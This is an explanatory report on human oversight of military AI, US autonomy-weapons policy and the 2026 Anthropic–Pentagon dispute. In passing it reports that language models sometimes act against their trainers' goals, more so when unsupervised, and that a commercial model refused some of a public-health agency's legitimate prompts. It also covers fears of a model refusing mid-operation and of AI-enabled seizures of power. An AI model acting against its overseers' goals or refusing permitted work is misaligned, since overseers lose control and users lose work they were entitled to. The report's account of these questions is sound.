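# Why some AI developers insist on human oversight of military AI, and the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

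## Military AI, human oversight and developers' usage rules

Military artificial intelligence is AI that armed forces use for tasks such as sorting intelligence, planning operations and guiding weapons. Missile seekers and air defences have used narrow forms of it for decades. More recently, armed forces have begun using large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Private companies build these models mainly for civilian customers and then supply them to governments under contract, usually with their own rules about how customers may use them.

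In February 2026 those rules led to an open dispute. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) wanted the right to put Claude to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its bans on two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government cut ties with the company and labelled it a supply chain risk. Two courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite rulings on that label. Much of the argument is about how much a human must decide when software takes part in an attack.

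### From sensor to strike

The kill chain is the military term for the series of steps that ends in an attack. Suppose a force is hunting a mobile missile launcher. Drones and satellites send back video and images, and listening stations pick up radio and telephone traffic. Analysts search this material for signs of the launcher, check a promising sighting against other sources, and track the vehicle if it moves. Someone then nominates it as a target. Planners choose an aircraft and a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and ask lawyers whether the attack would be legal. A commander approves or rejects the attack. If it is approved, a crew releases the weapon, and analysts study new images to judge what it hit.

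Software can be used at nearly every step. Image-recognition programs, which are not language models, have marked vehicles and buildings in drone video since the late 2010s. A language model is suited to the large volume of text that accompanies the video. It can translate and summarise intercepted conversations, gather the reports that mention one vehicle, and answer an analyst's questions about them. At later steps, it can rank possible targets and propose a list, or draft the plan itself, matching targets to available aircraft and writing the order for a commander to sign.

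In the most autonomous case, engineers could connect a model to a weapon's controls so that it picks a target and attacks without anyone approving the choice. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the government, lists as undisputed that Claude can already carry out tasks without continuous direction when it has access to software tools. It also lists as undisputed that language models sometimes act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that this risk grows when they act with little or no supervision.

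A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who then decides what to do. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, is one example. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no human decision on each attack. The difference does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, selects its targets without a language model. Even the most advanced model is decision support if it only writes a list for an officer.

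People can oversee a weapon in two ways. A person "in the loop" approves each attack before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches a weapon that chooses targets and fires by itself, and can stop it. If nobody does either, the human is "out of the loop". When an officer who must approve attacks is distracted or loses the radio link, no attack takes place, but when a supervising officer is distracted, the attack goes ahead. Supervision therefore protects people only when the supervisor can see what the weapon is about to do, understands it, and has time to act. A ship's crew doesn't have that time when missiles are seconds away.

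The line between autonomous and human-controlled weapons is not always clear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and security policy journal Just Security, points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them in a mode where a person selects the target. Software can also blur the line. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software kill chain should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a program that finds, ranks and assigns targets deserves the same scrutiny as a missile, even if an officer gives the final approval.

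### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department has had its own policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012. The core requirement of *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it in January 2023, keeps the same core requirement. CNAS (2023), a defence think tank, compared the two texts line by line and drew attention to the unchanged wording, which US diplomats had put at the centre of their position in United Nations talks.

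The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that it does. The primer adds that human judgment over the use of force means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon for one hour into a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships may have met the standard without seeing the ship that the weapon sinks.

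How much judgment is "appropriate" depends on the case. The US government called the word "a flexible term" in a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, because the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three leave the required level of judgment or oversight to the word "appropriate".

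The directive's definitions are more exact, and they turn on who selects the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may still find and track targets, put them in order of priority, time the shot and steer the missile.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
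- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but its design lets an operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a certain model. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against a column already in view, but autonomous if it is programmed to destroy any tank of that model it can find.

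Every weapon in these categories must be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so these rules do not demand the lowest possible risk.

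Besides the tests, most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it reaches the troops, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, intended targets or intended surroundings change substantially.

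Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review if their makers don't intend them to work autonomously in any mode. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt, as are systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

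The 2023 revision changed the procedure more than the substance. It lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise the reviewers, but defence specialists told the trade publication Breaking Defense that it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. As the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out, the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, and no government-wide policy fills the gap. It also excludes cyber operations, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters for language models, because software that reads intercepts or drafts target lists is not, on the usual reading, a weapon, so the review process does not cover it. Nor does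 the directive cover surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other red line.

The Department did not change the directive in 2025 or early 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The update must fit a policy of faster adoption with fewer "unnecessary barriers", though the policy also calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article, still described the update as yet to come, and it is unclear from public records since then whether the Department issued one. The 2023 version is the latest whose wording is known for certain, and the Department can replace it without a vote in Congress.

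The Department is meanwhile preparing to use far more robotic weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a 30 November memo that gives a new four-star headquarters until 1 October 2027 to reach its first operational capability. The headquarters' stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. A person can fly a drone remotely and choose its targets, but a force with thousands of unmanned systems will have a strong incentive to let software choose more of the targets.

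### Usage policies and Claude Gov

A usage policy is the part of a developer's terms that lists what customers may not do with its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes it as one of three layers of protection around the public version of Claude. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which can lead it to refuse a request. Second, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Third, customers promise to follow the usage policy.

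Rules written for the general public fit government work badly. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Anthropic made separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The Defense Department has used them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

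Claude Gov had looser terms. By January 2026 its usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting an adversary's computers). It never permitted mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Neither ban covers decision support. Using a model to rank targets for an officer to approve or reject does not count as autonomous warfare, even if the officer relies heavily on the ranking.

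The technical safeguards were also weaker. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block a request or alter the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the Department uses the model. The court found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If a military user had broken it, the company might never have known. The two bans depended on the Department keeping its word, so agreeing to delete them from the contract would have removed all the protection the policy gave.

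### Developers' military rules before 2026

The first large fight over such limits took place inside Google. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. When employees learned of it, thousands signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. He said Google would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and grew into the targeting software that US forces use today.

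Google's list was a pledge about its own conduct, whereas OpenAI put its limit in a usage policy, which binds customers. Until January 2024 that policy explicitly barred "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. The company said some national security work fitted its mission, citing a project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on tools to secure open-source software. Later that year it agreed to work with Anduril, a maker of military drones, on defences against hostile drones.

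Other developers also loosened their rules in 2024. In June, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, although the standard licence forbade military use.

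Google's pledge lasted until 4 February 2025, when the company removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google could make the change without anyone's consent because the pledge was voluntary.

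## How the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon unfolded

Unlike Google's pledge, Anthropic's two bans were contract terms, so the Defense Department needed the company's consent to remove them. It did not ask for that consent for most of 2025. The bans were already in place when the Department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the Department's AI programmes, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, the civilian agency that handles much federal purchasing, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these facts as undisputed in its order of 27 August 2026, and added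 that the Department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

### The talks over GenAI.mil

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Department's staff access to commercial AI models. The Department's condition was that Anthropic remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans, because it thought Claude was unsafe for either use.

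Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argued the point by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, exchanging draft contract language. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in a strategy memo that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. Six days later, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits he proposed. He wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Department runs its operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Department and its principle of lawful use. Amodei offered more than once to help move the Department off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

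The two men later disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for. In a court declaration in March, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He considered this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and described the December remark as an offer to permit exceptions. Both descriptions can fit the same conversation, because an exception would have loosened the ban, but a commander with minutes to respond to an attack could not count on getting one by phone.

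The emails stayed polite while the public argument grew. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press.

### The Venezuela raid

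On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal later reported, according to Scientific American, that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who said the military had used the model during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela each said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had died.

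A senior administration official, quoted anonymously in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), said that after the raid an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been involved. According to the official, the question was asked in a way that implied disapproval, because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed specific operations with the Department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

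That denial does not rule out a question of some kind, so the accounts differ mainly over what the executive meant by it. Michael described what appears to be the same exchange as a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor that supports operations. The court could not tell from the administrative record whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Both sides accept that Amodei told the Department, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

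The dispute began before the raid, as the Department had asked for an end to all restrictions months earlier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account, from a podcast of 6 March, of how the raid changed the way the Pentagon's leaders saw their position. At the time, Claude was the only AI model cleared for classified systems. When Michael heard of the question to Palantir, he wondered what would happen if the software failed or "some guardrail picked up" in the middle of the next fight, and he took the worry to Hegseth. He said it was a "whoa moment" for the whole leadership, which realised how much it depended on one supplier. Claude Gov's monitoring tool could not block requests, but Michael also feared that the model itself might refuse one.

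### The ultimatum of 24 February

By mid-February the Department was openly considering ending its relationship with Anthropic. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Fortune (2026) that the relationship was under review and that partners had to be willing to help American forces "win in any fight". The senior official who spoke to Axios said that no option had been ruled out, but admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because the other companies were behind in specialised government uses.

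Hegseth and Amodei met at the Pentagon on Tuesday 24 February. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth brought his deputy, two under secretaries, his spokesman and the Department's top lawyer. One defence official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another person called it cordial. The fullest account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, who was there, and the government did not contest it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He did not say Claude was insecure or open to tampering.

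He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require private companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used it to get more vaccines and ventilators sooner from companies that already made them or could. The Pentagon, however, already had Claude and wanted Anthropic to change it. A senior official told Axios that the aim was to force the company to adapt the model to the military's needs without any safeguards. A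 defence consultant thought Anthropic could fight such an order in court by arguing that the law speeds up delivery of commercially available products, whereas Claude Gov was custom-built. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act, so no court had to decide the point.

A designation would push Claude out of military systems, whereas an order under the Act would keep it there against Anthropic's wishes. On Thursday 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused the Department's terms in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that the threats were "inherently contradictory" and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the Department could choose other contractors, and promised to help with a smooth transition if it did. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company said it was not leaving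 the talks, but that the Department's latest wording had made virtually no progress. Michael publicly called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex" in response.

### The announcements of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to strong-arm the Department. He wrote that if the company did not help during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with civil and criminal consequences.

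A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced a much wider ban, effective immediately, on any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts.

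Michael was still on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth's post appeared, according to a person quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The person said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers. If this single anonymous account is right, surveillance was at least as much of an obstacle in the final hours as weapons were. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

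In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic promised to challenge any designation in court. It also told customers that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the wider ban, because a designation could apply only to the use of Claude on the Department's contracts.

Federal agencies acted before receiving a formal order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the General Services Administration suspended access through its own AI platform. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Over the next several days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed, and the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Most of these agencies had no part in the argument over weapons.

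### The designation and the "very close" email

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. He acted under Section 3252, a 2010 procurement law that lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive information systems when an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. Michael had written the risk analysis behind the decision, a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on 4 March. The designation took effect immediately and had no end date, though the company had thirty days to appeal. The Department also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which later split the litigation between two courts.

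The letter was far narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national security systems, but did not forbid military suppliers from doing other business with the company. A company that sold boots to the military, for example, could still use Claude in its accounts department. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said on 5 March that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected.

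On the morning the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract. He had reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the Department's lawyers and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached revised wording, and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Two days earlier, his memo had called Anthropic a "hostile" party and an unacceptable threat to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the email hard to reconcile with the memo. In its view, Michael was negotiating by email while Hegseth and the president were separately punishing the company in public.

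On 4 March the news site The Information published a memo that Amodei had written to his staff on the evening of the announcements. In it, he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" and said that the Department disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and called it out of date. He said the two sides had had several days of productive conversations about working together within the two exceptions and about an orderly exit. The Pentagon announced the same day that the designation was in force. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), judged that this appeared to close off further negotiation. The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

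### Removing Claude from military systems

In a memo, the Department's chief information officer ordered all its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contracts. The California court dates the memo to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. With either date, the deadline fell at the start of September.

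The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the announcements, and American forces were using Claude in it. Claude was one of the main tools in the Maven Smart System, according to a CNBC report cited by The Next Web (2026). Amodei offered to keep supplying the models and engineering support at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month even to start replacing Claude in the Iran operations.

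On 26 March, the California court issued a preliminary injunction suspending the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Department to keep using Claude, and in April the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the other law, so the Department continued removing Claude. By then the dispute had also affected Anthropic's civilian business. More than a hundred corporate customers had told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took full effect.

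Other parts of the government were meanwhile moving closer to the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used its new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in software. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos around then. The administration was still divided in September, when *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described it as "not entirely aligned" on the company. Comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had prompted the Pentagon to reaffirm its blacklisting of Anthropic.

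The Pentagon missed its deadline by a few weeks. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said Maven had switched "months ago" and the remaining work would follow by the end of the month. He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. These comparisons are weak evidence, because Michael had led the break with Anthropic and gave no test results.

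On 5 October the BBC reported that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. A South Korean report on the BBC's story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

The California court set aside the Section 3252 designation on 27 August 2026, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the judges would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In early December, the designation that the D.C. Circuit had upheld remained in force, and neither side had announced a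 settlement or a new contract.

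## The case for limits set by the developer

Anthropic banned mass surveillance of Americans on principle, but it banned fully autonomous weapons mostly because it did not trust the models of early 2026 to run them. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Defense Department on research to make them more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted. Some of the company's arguments would therefore no longer apply if models improved, while others would grow stronger.

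### What the red lines allowed

The usage policy prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei's statement said he meant weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both choosing a target and attacking it. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. The ban did not cover decision support.

It is unclear whether this description covers a gun that fires by itself while an officer watches, ready to stop it. Such a gun does not take the human out of the loop entirely, but Directive 3000.09 counts it as autonomous. In his emails to Emil Michael, Amodei seems to have tried to deal with such cases by treating defensive weapons differently from offensive ones. Such a rule could let a ship shoot down incoming missiles automatically but stop a drone from hunting people on its own. According to The Next Web (2026), Michael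 rejected the distinction, writing that "there is no distinction in our world" between the two.

The surveillance ban might not have protected foreigners living in the United States. Amodei's statement refers to "mass domestic surveillance", which would include everyone in the country, but the usage policy covered only "mass surveillance of Americans". The ban also did not cover foreign intelligence work, which Amodei said he supported if it was lawful.

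Some human rights groups thought the limits far too weak. In Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), Maddy Batt, a legal fellow at the organisation, said the limits permitted mass surveillance of non-citizens and mass civilian death like that in Gaza and Iran. Batt was right about their scope, since neither ban restricted how many people a strike could kill if a human had chosen the target. The four organisations behind the brief also alleged that Claude was already helping the Department commit war crimes in Iran, but no court has ruled on the allegation.

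### Reliability

Claude makes mistakes, and a mistake in choosing a target can kill the wrong people. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, argues that Claude is unsafe for lethal autonomous warfare because, like all AI models, it can produce inaccurate results and behave unpredictably, and an error could contribute to the deaths of American service members or civilians. Amodei told CBS that today's systems are "nowhere near reliable enough", in a clip replayed on WNYC's *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff*.

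Even a small error rate matters when real targets are rare. Suppose drones search an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and the model classifies 99% of vehicles correctly. It finds 99 of the launchers, but it also mistakes 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles for launchers, so half of the vehicles on its list are not launchers. An officer who checks the list properly can remove them, but a fully autonomous weapon would attack them. Software errors also tend to repeat. A thousand drones running the same model might all misread an odd shadow, whereas soldiers looking at it would not all make the same mistake.

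Some employees of Anthropic's competitors share this worry. *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) reported that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief on 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued. (An amicus brief is an argument that outsiders submit to help a court.) According to Newswav, the employees argued that current systems cannot safely or reliably handle lethal targeting on their own. Four days later they filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June, employees of both companies told the California court that lethal autonomous weapons pose several risks without human oversight (Briseño, 2026, *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*).

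The employees signed in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026), so the brief does not show OpenAI's or Google's position. OpenAI had just made its own deal with the Pentagon. But the signatories build similar models, and their employers stood to gain business if the government shut Anthropic out, so commercial interest does not explain their support.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven when Google employees protested against it, also supported Anthropic. He wrote that he sympathised with Anthropic more than he had with Google in 2018. Fortune (2026) quoted him as calling the red lines "reasonable" and large language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. Read literally, his doubts went further than Anthropic's, since the company was willing to let the Department use Claude for planning and intelligence.

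The reliability argument's weak point is its lack of published evidence. Amodei gave no error rate or test result in his statement, and he did not say how reliable a model would have to be. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic based its view on its own training and testing of Claude. That is a sensible basis, but outsiders cannot check it. The argument would also no longer apply once a model proved reliable enough, and Anthropic's offer of joint research suggests that the company accepted this.

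### Human judgment and the power to refuse

Amodei's second reason for keeping people involved was that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the "critical judgment" of professional troops. This is a different skill from recognising a target. A drone might correctly identify an enemy soldier but fail to see that he is trying to surrender, or track the right truck but miss that its crew has begun loading wounded people into it. If judgment is only a skill of this kind, a better model could learn it, and this argument would no longer apply either.

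Troops can also refuse an order, however, and better models do not replace that protection. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei observed that today's autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. With an automated army, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation. He mainly feared that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could command a drone army. He had the same fear about democracies. The United States has legal barriers against turning its forces on its own population, such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers in domestic law enforcement. But he argued that a government might get around these barriers because AI tools need so few operators.

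On this argument, a more capable weapon is more dangerous, because someone planning to seize power would want an army of drones that never misidentifies anyone and never disobeys. Making drones more reliable therefore doesn't remove the concern, and may make it more urgent.

This argument does not justify exactly the ban that Anthropic had in its contract. Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes what he would like the law to require. Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal review panel might control an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority and obey it. He would ban both the police and the military from using such weapons inside the United States, but he accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against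 foreign adversaries.

The fear of a seizure of power supports a permanent ban at home and external checks on weapons used abroad. To justify a complete ban abroad, Anthropic must also argue that the models are unreliable or that the checks do not yet exist. A government could bring home a drone army it had built for a foreign war, which is a good reason to decide, before building it, who can switch it off.

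### What the maker knows

In his email of 15 January, Amodei had based the two limits on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. A developer trains the model, tests it before release and hears about its failures from many kinds of customer. An officer who has watched Claude summarise a thousand reports correctly cannot easily tell what kind of report it would get wrong.

In the surveillance talks, for example, Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. An intelligence lawyer reading the contract would have no reason to think of this, because it is a prediction about how the model behaves. If the prediction is right, an analyst could accidentally break the rules on collecting Americans' data.

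The maker's advantage shrinks after delivery. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, so the Department finds out how Claude performs during an operation and Anthropic does not. The same lack of information weakens another of Amodei's claims, that to Anthropic's knowledge the two bans had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. Anthropic could easily have missed an officer who gave up on a task because of the bans.

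A developer's understanding of its own model is also incomplete. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Anthropic has learned how Claude fails largely by observing its mistakes.

The argument from the maker's knowledge may still hold as models improve, because each new model can fail in new ways. It would be weaker if the developer shared its test results and the Department's specialists could repeat the tests. It is also a stronger argument for listening to the developer than for giving it the final word, because a developer can know how often a machine fails without knowing whether a commander should accept that risk to save a unit under attack. The developer's knowledge does give it good grounds for refusing to vouch for its product.

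### Surveillance on a scale the law did not foresee

Amodei wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Records that may reveal little individually can together show where someone worships, which doctor they see and who their friends are. The work needed to combine them used to give people some protection, but a language model can do most of it. If an analyst needed one hour to build each profile by hand, profiling 250 million adults would take 125,000 analysts a full year.

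In the January essay, Amodei wrote that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public places, since people on a street corner have little claim to privacy. Until recently, no agency could have listened to so much audio, but AI could transcribe all of it, connect the speakers and estimate the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He called domestic mass surveillance an entirely illegitimate use and a "bright red line", but considered autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies also need them for defence.

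This argument still applies as models improve, because accuracy would not make such surveillance acceptable. A model that made fewer mistakes about people's loyalties would be more useful to a government that wanted to punish dissent. A change in the law could answer the argument. In January, Amodei supported civil liberties legislation and raised the possibility of a constitutional amendment, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he called for Congress to stop agencies from buying data in bulk for domestic surveillance.

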